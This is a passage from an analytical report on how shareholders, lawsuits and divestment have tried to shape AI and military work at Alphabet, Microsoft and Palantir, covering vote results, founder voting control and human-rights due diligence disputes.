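| Equal voting rights | 31.10% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Report on AI data usage | 12.21% | 32.4% | 37.6% |
| AI oversight in the audit committee's charter | 3.73% | 9.9% | 11.5% |

The last column comes from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which removes all Class B votes instead of only those of current directors and officers. Other people hold about 8% of Class B shares. They would lose most of their voting power under the proposal to give every share one vote, so many of them probably opposed it, and support among ordinary investors was probably nearer 96% than 82%. Both columns are estimates because Alphabet doesn't publish results by share class.

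Founder control explains why the equal-voting proposal failed. It would have won about 79% of the vote if each Class A and Class B share had carried one vote, even with every Class B holder opposed. The proposal for an AI data report would still have lost, with about 31%, and the AI oversight proposal would have stayed below 10%. Applying the 2026 value of *c* to earlier years gives a rough estimate of outside support for the requests about military work, about a quarter in 2022 and 12% in 2025. Founder control therefore did not override majority support for those requests either.

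The founders' votes affect which proposals can come back, because they count toward the resubmission thresholds. The AI oversight proposal needed 5% to return and won 3.73%. The AI data report, on the ballot for at least the second time, needed 15% and won 12.21%. (*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* lists it as clear to return, but applies the 5% threshold.) If only outside holders' votes had counted, both would have cleared their thresholds easily, as would the 2025 request on conflict areas. The founders can keep a subject off the ballot for years, even when a sizeable minority of other investors wants to vote on it again.

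Outside shareholders also cannot vote out directors on their own, because Alphabet requires a nominee to win a majority and insiders can provide one by themselves. John Hennessy, who chairs the board and the committee that evaluates shareholder proposals, received 85.0% of the vote in 2026. If all the insiders backed him, he won only about 60% of the outside vote, which would worry a director at a company with one vote per share.

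### Alphabet's case and the filers' answers

Alphabet's board defended the share structure as protection from short-term pressure. The founders wrote in 2004 that they were building a company for "stability over long time horizons," and the board argued that this stability had allowed Alphabet to take large risks, including its early work on AI. The board also cited its independent chair and key committees made up entirely of independent directors. The filers, the Catholic investor Mercy Investment Services and a pension plan run by NorthStar Asset Management, replied that the company takes the public's money without giving the public an equal say. They proposed phasing out the extra votes over about seven years. They added that Page and Brin no longer run the company, and that insiders had used their votes to create the non-voting Class C shares against other shareholders' wishes.

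The board's argument has some force for anyone who cares about safety, because founders who can ignore the market can also turn down profitable work. Google gave up Project Maven under pressure from its employees, and no outside investor had the votes to stop it. Outside investors also lacked the votes to stop the company from dropping its weapons pledge seven years later. Equal voting would make Alphabet answer to its outside shareholders, but they might be no keener on restraint than the founders. In 2026, only about a tenth of outside shareholders' votes supported writing AI oversight into a committee charter.

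SHARE submitted that AI oversight proposal on behalf of the United Church of Canada's pension plan. It would have formally assigned the audit committee to oversee the responsible development and use of AI and the risks to human rights. The board answered that AI affects so much of Alphabet's business that all the directors should oversee it, and that broad committee charters let them be "nimble and flexible". It added that the directors, given their scientific and technical experience, did not need the extra instruction.

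SHARE replied that spreading oversight across the full board and three committees leaves no one clearly accountable. It noted that Microsoft and Meta had put oversight of responsible or generative AI into committee charters, and it cited a Glass Lewis survey in which almost half of US investors thought a charter or similar document should cover the subject. Support for the proposal was far lower. Some of the investors surveyed may have been satisfied with Alphabet's committees, and others may support the practice but dislike imposing it on a particular board. The board's preference for flexibility has some merit, since a charter can assign a duty without ensuring that directors perform it well. But if the duty were written down, shareholders would at least know whom to question about a change such as the removal of the weapons pledge.

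Alphabet responded to Zevin's proposal by describing how it protects data: security built into its products, privacy reviews, independent audits of its cloud services, and public figures on government requests for users' information. It also noted that Google Cloud may not use customers' data for its own purposes, such as advertising. These measures address the risk that Google or an outsider will misuse a customer's data. Zevin was at least as worried about what customers themselves might do, such as an army using Google's tools to choose targets, but Alphabet did not mention Nimbus or military use in its reply.

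Zevin Asset Management counted 34 co-filers with more than $2.2 billion of Alphabet shares, and said investors managing $1.15 trillion across all their holdings had raised the same concerns with the board. JLens, which had also campaigned against the human rights proposal at Amazon, said the real aim was to stigmatize Alphabet's business with one country. Zevin answered that the request covered governments everywhere and named Saudi Arabia and US immigration enforcement as other concerns. Both descriptions have some basis, because the resolution names no country but Nimbus is the only government contract in its supporting statement. The proposal won about 16% of the outside vote by the formula above.

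The most popular AI proposal came from the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group. It asked for a yearly report on the risks of using data unethically or improperly to build AI, and on what Alphabet does to reduce them. The group cited personal information, copyrighted work, and Alphabet's long-standing ties to US intelligence agencies, which it feared could lead to surveillance of Americans. One of Zevin's concerns was similar, but this proposal won twice as many votes as Zevin's. Alphabet replied that it tracks the origin and use of data across all its AI models and lets publishers keep their sites out of AI training.

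At the 2025 meeting, Glass Lewis had recommended voting for the data report and against the request on conflict areas. Data sourcing is also a familiar legal risk for an AI company, because authors and regulators can sue over it, and investors can support such a report without taking a position on any war.

Proposals did not win support simply because they were conservative. In 2026, the National Center for Public Policy Research's request for a report on viewpoint diversity among Alphabet's leaders won 0.16% of the vote. A proposal about "politicized" content moderation, filed by Bowyer Research for the Heritage Foundation, won 0.21%. In 2025, Alphabet's shareholders rejected AI proposals from filers as different as the National Legal and Policy Center, the Christian fund manager Inspire Investing and SHARE, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights,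 Free Speech* (2025).

### What a lawsuit obtained

Shareholders changed the structure of Alphabet's board in 2025 through a derivative suit. Two institutional investors had demanded board records under Section 220 in 2021, and used what they received to sue Page, Brin, Pichai and other current and former directors and officers on the company's behalf. The *Unopposed Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Approval of Settlement* (2025), filed by their law firm, Scott+Scott, describes the case. The suit alleged that the board had overseen systematic anticompetitive conduct in advertising, search and the Google Play app store, which exposed Alphabet to government investigations and private lawsuits. According to the complaint, the directors ignored repeated warnings because insiders controlled the board. This oversight claim put the directors at risk of personal liability, which an advisory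 vote cannot do.

The parties settled before any court ruled on whether the directors had done wrong. Scott+Scott described four parts to the agreement:

- a Risk and Compliance Committee of the board, to take over regulatory matters from the audit committee;
- new internal compliance rules and two management committees, the more senior of which reports to the chief executive and the new board committee;
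- at least $500 million over ten years to pay for the reforms;
- a policy of preserving internal messages that Google had previously let disappear.

None of these requires the directors to pay Alphabet damages.

In *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*, Judge Rita Lin (2025) questioned how much of this was new, noting that the $500 million was a total and not an addition to existing spending. She also asked how a committee designed to pass warnings to the board would help if the problem was a board that ignored them. *Response to June 18 Court Order ECF No. 90 Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) said that directors would now carry out "direct and regular oversight", which would help them engage with future warnings. That would make inaction harder to excuse, but it does not change the founders' control of the board.

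At the July 8 hearing, Lin compared the spending pledge to promising her son an allowance of at least $15 when he had been getting $20 for years (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Transcript of Proceedings*, 2025). Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said the company had spent $11 million on its central compliance project in 2022, $40 million in 2023 and $78 million in 2024. At the 2024 rate, spending would pass $500 million in under seven years. Feldman said the project covered only part of Alphabet's compliance costs and that he expected the company to spend the money well before the ten years were up. The company had taken five years to spend nearly all of a similar ten-year, $310 million commitment from an earlier settlement.

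Lin thought that government investigations had probably caused most of the internal reforms, but she saw "real value" in the new committee. Feldman told her the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and had been a bigger fight than the money. Both sides wanted her to approve the deal, so neither had much reason to dispute this. Still, the timing supports him. The parties had agreed by May 2025 to create the committee. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* suggests that SHARE's AI oversight proposal may have prompted it, but in that 2026 proposal SHARE objects to charter changes that Alphabet made in October 2025, after the agreement.

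Lin gave the settlement final approval on September 30 and awarded the plaintiffs' lawyers $37 million of the $80 million they wanted, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*. According to Bloomberg Government's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025), her court will handle any dispute over enforcement. Alphabet therefore cannot drop these reforms as freely as it dropped the weapons pledge.

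The suit got this far because the founders could not use their shares to control it, and because the plaintiffs could cite antitrust cases that governments had already brought. Investors who object to a lawful military contract would lack such evidence. Even with strong antitrust evidence, the suit changed only how the board oversees the company. The courts hearing the antitrust cases were left to decide which business practices Google had to give up.

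The Risk and Compliance Committee began work in October 2025 and met once that year. It has the same three members as the audit committee, and Roger Ferguson chairs both. Alphabet says the committee oversees the company's main legal, policy, reputational and operational risks and its compliance with the law. The committee can investigate any matter it considers necessary, with full access to the company's records and staff. The duties Alphabet lists do not include approving contracts or holding back an AI model.

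Alphabet says the committee covers AI "as needed", so the directors can examine a model's safety but do not have to do so on any schedule. Feldman said that within two years most of the settlement money might go toward complying with European AI regulation. That spending would cover safety only where the law requires it. Alphabet's description of the committee does not mention defence work, but the directors could examine a military contract as a reputational risk, or under their duty to evaluate the company's position on important social and political issues.

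In the same reorganization, Alphabet deleted the wording on civil and human rights that it had added to the audit committee's charter in 2020. It told shareholders that broader language would let its committees respond to new risks. Alphabet therefore made the change that investors had won in court, but also removed the written duty that had most clearly covered military use of Google's technology.

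## Microsoft: investors and the Israeli military's use of its cloud

Microsoft has one class of stock with one vote per share, and no founder controls the company. A shareholder proposal passes if it wins a majority of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, so outside investors could win an advisory vote. They had an unusually good reason to press the company in 2025, because Microsoft had just cut off services to part of the Israeli military, a few months after its own review had found nothing wrong. But a proposal for a report on how well Microsoft detects misuse by customers won only about 26% of the vote.

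### A review that found nothing

Microsoft sells Israel's defence ministry software, professional services, storage and computing on its Azure cloud, and AI services such as translation. Microsoft (2025) described this as a standard commercial relationship, with the same terms of use that apply to any other customer. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, the company also gave the Israeli government emergency help to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others.

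During the war that followed, press reports alleged that the armed forces were using Azure and Microsoft's AI to target civilians in Gaza, and some Microsoft employees protested. The company reviewed the matter internally and hired an outside firm to gather more facts, including through interviews with dozens of employees. On May 15, 2025, it announced that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza or that the ministry had broken its terms.

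Microsoft acknowledged two gaps in this finding. It could not see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what happens on the ministry's government cloud, which other companies supply. But the review also missed things that people inside Microsoft knew. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, an analysis by the human rights think tank IHRB, some engineers were apparently aware that the military's stored data included raw intelligence. Staff in Israel, including veterans of the signals intelligence agency Unit 8200, seemed to understand what it was for. IHRB concludes that the review cleared Microsoft partly because the best-informed people disclosed the least.

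### The August reports and the September cut-off

Fifty-nine shareholders who together held more than $80 million of Microsoft stock filed a proposal on July 1, 2025, about the company's human rights due diligence, according to their briefing, *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*. Human rights due diligence is a company's process for finding and reducing harm that customers may do with its products. On August 6, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls it had collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank.

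Microsoft responded on August 15 that its standard terms prohibited such use. It hired the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical consultants, for a second review because the newspaper had made "additional and precise allegations." The investigators worked from Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open the ministry's files, because Microsoft promises its customers not to look at their content.

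On September 25, Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence for "elements" of the newspaper's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft had therefore disabled some subscriptions used by one unit of the ministry, along with specific storage and AI services. Smith didn't name the unit, but IHRB identifies it as Unit 8200.

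Microsoft's other business with the ministry continued. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, lists the same kinds of products for the ministry as its May 2025 statement: software, professional services, Azure and AI services, including translation. Microsoft still helps Israel defend its networks against attack. *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a notice to Microsoft's shareholders from Investor Advocates for Social Justice, cites reports of at least 635 active subscriptions in the Israeli military. It adds that Azure supports two systems Israel uses to run its permit regime for Palestinians.

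The cut-off may not have interrupted the surveillance for long. Microsoft's summary mentions press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud. Microsoft could refuse to store the recordings on its own servers, but it could not control what the army did with them afterwards.

### The votes of 2024 and 2025

Shareholders had raised the issue of Microsoft's military customers before. PRI's *Defense Customer Use of Microsoft Technology* reproduces an earlier proposal for an independent report on whether governments' use of its technology, including under defence contracts, could contribute to human rights violations. PRI's *Report on Risks of Weapons Development* gives the wording of a different proposal, from December 2024, which asked for an independent report on the financial and reputational risks of being known as a company that helps develop weapons.

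The 2025 proposal asked the board to assess how effective Microsoft's due diligence was at "preventing, identifying, and addressing" misuse of its AI and cloud products that violates human rights or international humanitarian law, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. An individual shareholder's proposal on the same ballot asked for a report on data centers in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records.

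The 2025 results below come from Microsoft's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2025), the 2024 result from its equivalent filing, and the earliest from PRI. Norges Bank Investment Management publishes its own votes. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Meeting | Request | In favour | Norges Bank | Glass Lewis's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Report on government and defence customers' use of Microsoft technology | 20.43% | – | – |
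| December 2024 | Report on risks of weapons development | 15.26% | Against | For |
| December 2024 | Report on data operations in "human rights hotspots" | – | For | Against |
| December 2025 | Report on data operations in "human rights hotspots" | 27.48% | For | – |
| December 2025 | Report on human rights due diligence | 26.34% | Against | Against |
| December 2025 | Report on AI data usage oversight | 13.36% | Against | – |

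The earliest proposal and the due diligence proposal covered much the same question. Support rose by only about six points between them, even though Microsoft had by then confirmed part of a newspaper's account of serious misuse. Most investors who had voted no before seem to have treated the misuse as a problem the company was already fixing.

The two main proxy advisers disagreed about the due diligence report in 2025. ISS recommended voting for it, which GeekWire called a rare endorsement, while Glass Lewis recommended voting against it. A year earlier Glass Lewis had backed the weapons report, saying more disclosure could help shareholders understand the risks of military work, but that proposal won much less support. ISS's advice probably helped the 2025 proposal. The new evidence and different wording will have helped too, and the vote totals don't show how much each contributed.

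On November 30, 2025, Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported for Bloomberg that Norway's oil fund, managed by Norges Bank, was backing Microsoft, while Fouche and Adomaitis reported for Reuters that it would vote for a human rights report that Microsoft opposed. Both reports were correct, because the fund took different positions on two shareholder proposals. It supported the one asking Microsoft to disclose more about operating in countries with serious human rights problems. It opposed the one on due diligence, giving its standard reason for a no vote, that the company did not appear to have "significant gaps" in how it managed or reported the risk.

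That reason is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's first review in 2025, which missed what a newspaper found three months later. The fund may have given more weight to the cut-off and the second review, as signs that Microsoft corrects its mistakes. Norway was also reconsidering its rules for excluding companies at the time, but the fund did not connect its vote to that in its explanation.

Norges Bank held 1.35% of Microsoft in June 2025, a stake worth about $50 billion. If it still held that many shares in December and voted them all, it cast about 100 million votes. The hotspots proposal received only 70 million more votes than the due diligence proposal, so the fund's choice alone accounts for the difference. With the fund's support, the due diligence proposal would have won about 28% of the vote. To pass, it needed about 1.2 billion votes to switch sides, equivalent to about twelve holders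 the size of Norges Bank. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and broad opposition among outside investors defeated the proposal.

Some of the organized opposition came from JLens, which had campaigned against similar proposals at Amazon and Alphabet. According to ADL (2025), JLens said that the Microsoft proposal was aligned with the movement to boycott Israel and that it demanded "conflict-specific" due diligence aimed at one country. The proposal's request names no country, but its supporting argument relied heavily on Israel. Jewish investors were on both sides, and members of the Jewish Investor Network co-filed the proposal when it returned in 2026.

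### How Microsoft says it oversees customers

The board's Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee is responsible for human rights and AI policy. Microsoft says it carries out regular due diligence on the company as a whole, particular products and sensitive regions, and usually hires outside experts for formal human rights impact assessments. Its contracts prohibit customers from using its services to violate human rights. It publishes a yearly Human Rights Transparency Report and has released summaries of an impact assessment of generative AI and of a 2025 study of its main human rights risks.

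The board opposed the due diligence proposal, and the company's materials for the meeting emphasized improvements already under way. On November 5, a month before the vote, Microsoft filed a supplement to its proxy statement with the SEC, *Additional Information Regarding 2025 Annual Shareholders Meeting* (2025). It contained a message telling employees about a channel where they could report misuse of Microsoft's technology, anonymously if they wished, and about a stronger review of sensitive contracts before signing. Microsoft filed the message because it concerned the subject of the proposal.

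The filers asked whether Microsoft's procedures work, and a list of those procedures doesn't answer that. Microsoft already had a human rights program, contract terms against mass surveillance and a completed review when The Guardian published its report. The company's best defence, like Amazon's, is its customers' privacy. But the second review found relevant evidence in billing records and emails without violating that privacy. Microsoft could have checked those records earlier, though it might not have known what to look for, since heavy use of storage by a defence ministry is not suspicious in itself.

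Microsoft's directors face little legal risk over the Israeli military's use of its cloud. The company is incorporated in Washington State, whose courts are not bound by Delaware's rulings on the oversight duty. Even under Delaware's standard, a plaintiff would struggle because the board had a committee responsible for the issue and the company investigated the allegations within days.

### The 2026 summary and a second vote

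Microsoft published its five-page summary of the second review on June 4, 2026. Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, and the company announced work in five areas:

- stricter review of national security contracts before signing;
- closer oversight of employees' security clearances in certain countries outside the US;
- periodic reviews of its acceptable use policies as circumstances change, including in conflict zones;
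- more guidance for employees on what those policies mean in practice;
- more ways for employees to raise concerns, including the channel it had opened in November.

The second item bears on why the first review failed, because an employee with a clearance from a foreign government may know what a customer is doing and be unable to tell headquarters. Microsoft promised only a "closer look" and clearer guidance, and gave no timetable.

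The investors filed their proposal again. In *Why Investors Re-Filed the HRDD Shareholder Proposal, Despite Microsoft's Summary-of-Findings Report*, Investor Advocates for Social Justice commends Microsoft for publishing the summary but objects that it covers only one case, includes no remedy for the people affected, and does not connect the departure of Microsoft's country manager in Israel to the investigation. The group also objects that Microsoft had announced most of the improvements before the 2025 vote. The Decoder reports in *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* that nobody examined the contents of the military's data.

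The filers overstate what Microsoft confirmed. They write that its report confirmed the ministry had stored recordings from mass surveillance on Azure, but the words they quote are Microsoft's description of The Guardian's allegation. Microsoft confirmed only that the ministry used storage in the Netherlands and AI services, and it could not confirm more without opening the files. The filers' wider criticism holds, because Microsoft has still not published an assessment of how well its due diligence works.

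The 2026 proposal, published by IPJC (2026), a Catholic justice group, repeats the previous year's request. The Religious of the Sacred Heart of Mary, a Catholic order, leads the filing. It and 55 other shareholders hold more than $300 million of Microsoft stock, almost four times as much as the filers held in 2025 but only around 0.01% of the company. They now cite cases beyond Israel, including cloud services for a Chinese surveillance company implicated in the repression of Uyghurs and growing use of Azure by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Microsoft says it does not believe ICE uses its cloud for mass surveillance, though some employees have filed internal ethics reports about the agency's use of it.

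Shareholders vote on December 8, 2026. The 2025 result exceeded even the highest threshold for returning a proposal to the ballot, and Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). A separate proposal would split the roles of chair and chief executive. Satya Nadella holds both (Reed, 2026, *Satya Nadella Holds Microsoft Ceo Role With Chairman Since June 2021*). Norges Bank voted against Nadella in 2024 and 2025 because he holds both roles, but he still won 93.46% of the vote in 2025.

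### Why Microsoft acted in September 2025

The due diligence vote cannot have caused the cut-off, because it took place ten weeks later. Investors filed the proposal before the cut-off, but Microsoft announced no new review in the five weeks between the filing and The Guardian's article. It announced one nine days after the article. The proposal had not requested a cut-off, and Microsoft did not produce the report that investors had requested. Amazon had done much the same in 2020, when it stopped selling face recognition to police but never commissioned the study its investors wanted.

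The journalism is the best-supported cause. Smith thanked The Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking its privacy commitments. Earlier press reports had led only to the review that found nothing. The August report was more specific and described a use that Microsoft's terms plainly prohibited. It is hard to determine whether a cloud service contributed to unlawful harm in a war, and Microsoft could respond to that question by pointing to a lack of evidence. Once its own records supported claims of mass surveillance, it had to enforce its contract or explain why it wouldn't.

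Employees had been pressing Microsoft for longer, raising these risks since 2024, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice. Microsoft cited their concerns as one reason for its first review. In August 2025, between the newspaper's report and the cut-off, current and former workers and local activists set up an encampment at the Redmond headquarters, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). Microsoft fired four workers who had taken part in protests, and it never accepted the organizers' demand to end all business with the Israeli military. The protests therefore don't explain why the company cut off this unit and kept the others. They probably made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter, and Smith addressed his announcement to employees.

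Legal exposure in Europe is the hardest of these causes to judge. Storing the recordings in the Netherlands could bring them under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which allows large fines. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties filed a complaint in December 2025, more than two months after the cut-off and so too late to have caused it, but Microsoft's lawyers could have seen the risk in August. In its public explanations, Microsoft mentions its terms of service and privacy principles but not European law. Lawyers directed both reviews, and Microsoft has not published their advice.

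Shareholders more plausibly had some influence over what came afterwards. Microsoft announced the new reporting channel a month before the vote and cited it in making its case to investors. In 2026 it listed shareholders among those whose concerns it had received, whereas in May 2025 it had mentioned only employees and the public. But Smith had promised in September to share "lessons learned", so some of these changes would probably have come without the proposal. The board's role is even less clear. Smith was not one of the twelve directors elected that December, and neither his announcement nor the 2026 summary mentions the board.

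## Palantir and Norway's oil fund: selling shares over military work

Palantir sells its data-analysis software to the US armed forces, Israel's defence ministry and the US immigration agency ICE, among others. Its founders, Alex Karp, Peter Thiel and Stephen Cohen, own about 7% of the shares but control almost exactly half the votes. So outside investors can hardly win any vote, unlike those at Microsoft, who could have won one about its military customers, though most of them voted no. Some investors who object to Palantir's work have sold their shares instead.

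### How the founders keep half the votes

Palantir's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes three classes of stock. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten. The founders also have 1,005,000 Class F shares in a trust, and these carry however many votes it takes to bring the founders' total to 49.999999%:

Class F votes = 49.999999% of all votes − votes of the founders' other shares

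In April 2026 outside holders had 2.28 billion votes and the founders' other shares had 1.02 billion, so the Class F shares carried the 1.27 billion needed to bring the founders about level. When the founders sell stock, the Class F shares gain enough votes to make up the loss. If the founders converted 10 million Class B shares into Class A and sold them, they would lose 100 million votes and outside holders would gain 10 million, so the Class F shares would gain 110 million. This continues as long as the founders together keep a minimum holding. A majority of the three founders decides how to cast most of their votes, though Thiel controls some of his separately. Anthropic now has a similar founder share.

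The founders formally hold just under half the votes. If every shareholder had voted in 2026, outside holders would have had 92 more votes than the founders, out of 4.56 billion. Someone with 50 Class A shares could have sided with the founders and defeated a proposal that every other outside holder supported.

In February 2026, the New York City Comptroller's *Letter to Palantir Technologies Requesting Third-Party Human Rights Risk Assessment* argued that this control gives the independent directors more responsibility to oversee Palantir's work for federal enforcement agencies. Thiel chairs the board, which has two standing committees. The duties Palantir lists for them include legal compliance and major risks but do not mention human rights or customers' conduct.

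### Two proposals in June 2026

Palantir's 2026 ballot included two shareholder proposals about how customers use its software. The Presbyterian Church (USA) requested an independent report on how Palantir determines whether customers' use of its defence products contributes to human rights harms or violations of the law of war, according to PRI's *Customer Use of Products Contributing to Human Rights Harms at Palantir Technologies*. The Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace, a Catholic order, asked Palantir to publish a human rights impact assessment of all its products. They focused mainly on ICE, which they said used Palantir's software to track people for detention and deportation.

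Palantir's board opposed both. It said an impact assessment would produce no "materially useful information" and that the company's contracts required confidentiality. It also called press reports about Palantir's work misleading. The sisters replied that an independent assessment would be a good way to correct false reports. Their proposal allowed Palantir to leave out proprietary information.

The sisters' proposal won 12.47% of the vote, according to PRI's *Human Rights Impact Assessment at Palantir Technologies*. Investor Advocates for Social Justice (2026), which worked with them, put support among outside holders at 56%. That figure is hard to reconcile with the voting formula. For shareholder proposals, the formula counts only shares represented at the meeting, so the founders had about half the votes and outside holders had the rest. With 12.47% of the total, the proposal would have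 won about 25% of the outside vote, close to the result of the due diligence proposal at Microsoft. For 56% to be right, insiders would have had to cast more than three-quarters of all votes.

The group says it removed all the Class F votes. It may have subtracted the maximum of 1.27 billion, although the number of Class F votes falls when outside holders don't vote. The 25% estimate could be somewhat low because it includes shares held by executives other than the founders and depends on how Palantir treats shares that brokers hold without voting instructions.

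The sisters filed the proposal again in October 2026. If it goes to a second vote, it will need 15% of all votes, or about 30% of outside votes, to qualify for a third. The new version cites the killing of 123 children in attacks on Iran. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Palantir's Maven system, which grew out of the Project Maven work Google gave up, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Investors cannot check this, and a report to shareholders probably would not help them,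 given Palantir's position on confidentiality. The war began more than three months before the June vote, but most outside votes still did not go to the sisters' proposal.

### The investors who sold

Storebrand Asset Management, a large Norwegian investor, announced in October 2024 that it had excluded Palantir because of its sales to Israel for use in the occupied Palestinian territories. According to Silicon UK's *Norwegian Investor Dumps Palantir Over AI Surveillance*, Storebrand believed that Palantir was supplying systems for "AI-based predictive policing" and feared that owning the shares might breach international humanitarian law or human rights. Norway's government had warned businesses that March about economic activity in Israeli settlements. Storebrand had asked Palantir for information in April but never got a reply, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

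Reuters reported at the time that the holding was worth about 262 million Norwegian crowns ($24 million). That was roughly 0.02% of Palantir. Investor Advocates for Social Justice said that ABP, the largest pension fund in the Netherlands, had also sold its shares by May 2026, and that members of several US state pension funds were pressing their funds to do the same.

Palantir has grown quickly since Storebrand sold its shares. The share price rose from about $45 in late October 2024 to about $178 at the end of 2025, so Storebrand missed about $70 million in gains. Annual revenue rose from $2.9 billion in 2024 to about $4.5 billion in 2025. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $1.63 billion, 85% higher than a year earlier, according to Quartr's *Palantir Technologies (PLTR) AGM 2026 summary*. Governments supplied over half of the company's revenue in 2024 and have since signed larger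 contracts. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the spending limit on its Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and that August the US Army agreed to a deal worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Investors who sold for ethical reasons may have slightly slowed the rise in Palantir's share price, but any such effect was far too small to see.

### Can selling shares change a company?

In theory, divestment raises a company's cost of capital. If some investors refuse to own a stock, the others have to hold more of it than they otherwise would, which leaves them less diversified. They will do so only at a lower price, which gives them a higher expected return. The company then raises less money for each new share it issues, and some of its projects are no longer worth funding. A standard model of portfolio choice gives the extra return as:

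extra return = *g* / (1 − *g*) × *w* × *A* × *σ*² × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *g* is the share of all investors' wealth held by those who refuse the stock, *w* is the company's share of the market, *A* measures how much investors dislike risk, *σ* is the stock's volatility, and *ρ* is its correlation with the rest of the market. Suppose investors with a tenth of all wealth boycott a volatile company that makes up 0.5% of the market. With *A* at 3, *σ* at 60% and *ρ* at 0.5, the extra return is 0.045 percentage points a year, which would make hardly any project unprofitable.

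The economists Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen made a fuller estimate in *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), based on how much money followed ethical rules and how many companies those rules excluded. They found that divestment raised the cost of capital by less than 0.005 percentage points. To raise it by a full percentage point, investors who refuse the shares would need to hold over 80% of all investable wealth. They also looked at companies that joined or left an index of socially responsible stocks, and could not detect any effect on the companies' value.

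Palantir is especially hard to pressure by selling shares. It joined the S&P 500 a month before Storebrand's announcement, and index funds had to buy far more of its stock than Storebrand owned. It earned $871 million in the first quarter of 2026 and has little need to sell new shares. A lower share price would still cost it something, because it pays employees partly in stock. Berk and van Binsbergen advise socially minded investors to keep their shares and vote to change the company. This is good advice for Microsoft's shareholders but of little use to Palantir's.

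Defenders of divestment can accept these numbers and argue that its main effect is stigma. Atif Ansar, Ben Caldecott and James Tilbury made this case in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign* (2013). When respected institutions publicly refuse to own a company, they can make it harder for the company to hire people and win customers, and easier for politicians to restrict it. Earlier campaigns, including those against tobacco and apartheid South Africa, helped bring about restrictive laws, although the public anger behind them would have influenced legislators anyway.

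Norms can also lead more investors to stay away. Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found in *The Price of Sin* (2009) that many pension funds and universities avoided alcohol, tobacco and gambling stocks, and that these stocks returned roughly 3 percentage points a year more than comparable ones. The theory predicts this for a widely shunned industry, though later researchers have attributed much of the difference to other traits, such as high profitability. Investors who don't share the norm earn the extra return.

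Stigma could lead Palantir to lose business with customers that depend on public trust. In Britain, over 200,000 people had signed a petition about its work with National Health Service data by April 2026, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But the Pentagon and ICE hired Palantir to do the work that Storebrand and the sisters object to, and a Nordic fund's disapproval gives them no reason to stop using it.

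### Palantir's answer, and the investors who agree

Karp presents military work as the purpose of the company. In January 2024 Palantir agreed to supply technology for Israel's war effort, and it held its first board meeting of the year in Tel Aviv. In March Karp told CNBC that employees had left over his support for Israel and that more would leave. He said the issue was wider than Israel, and asked, "Do you believe in the West?" CTech reported his view that a company hasn't really taken a position if no employee ever leaves over it.

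Karp argues that Western countries deserve the best technology for defending themselves. If Palantir refused to supply it, their armies would have to use something worse. Elected governments also decide which wars to fight and answer to voters for those decisions. Palantir's financial results show that the work is profitable. Whether the work is right depends on how customers use the software, and Palantir will not publish an assessment of that.

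Many investors want to own companies that do military work. The Global X Defense Tech ETF, which invests in military technology, has had Palantir among its largest holdings. Other investors own Palantir because it is in an index they track. BlackRock, Vanguard, State Street and Geode, which mostly run index funds, together own over 22% of the company. Attitudes to arms makers have also softened in Europe since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, and that change has reached Norway's oil fund, the investor best known for excluding companies on ethical grounds.

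### Norway suspends its exclusions

Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, known as the oil fund, is worth about $2.1 trillion and owns shares in more than 7,000 companies, including Palantir. In 2026 Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the fund, voted for all seven Palantir directors, including the founders. It had opposed a proposal at Microsoft similar to the sisters', but the sisters' allies say it backed theirs.

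From 2004 the fund's ethical guidelines allowed it to exclude companies for what they made, such as nuclear weapons or tobacco, or for how they behaved. An independent Council on Ethics investigated companies, heard their side, and recommended that the fund exclude them or keep them under observation. In recent years Norges Bank, the central bank, made the final decision and could press the company for changes instead. If the bank chose exclusion, the fund sold its shares and published the reasons.

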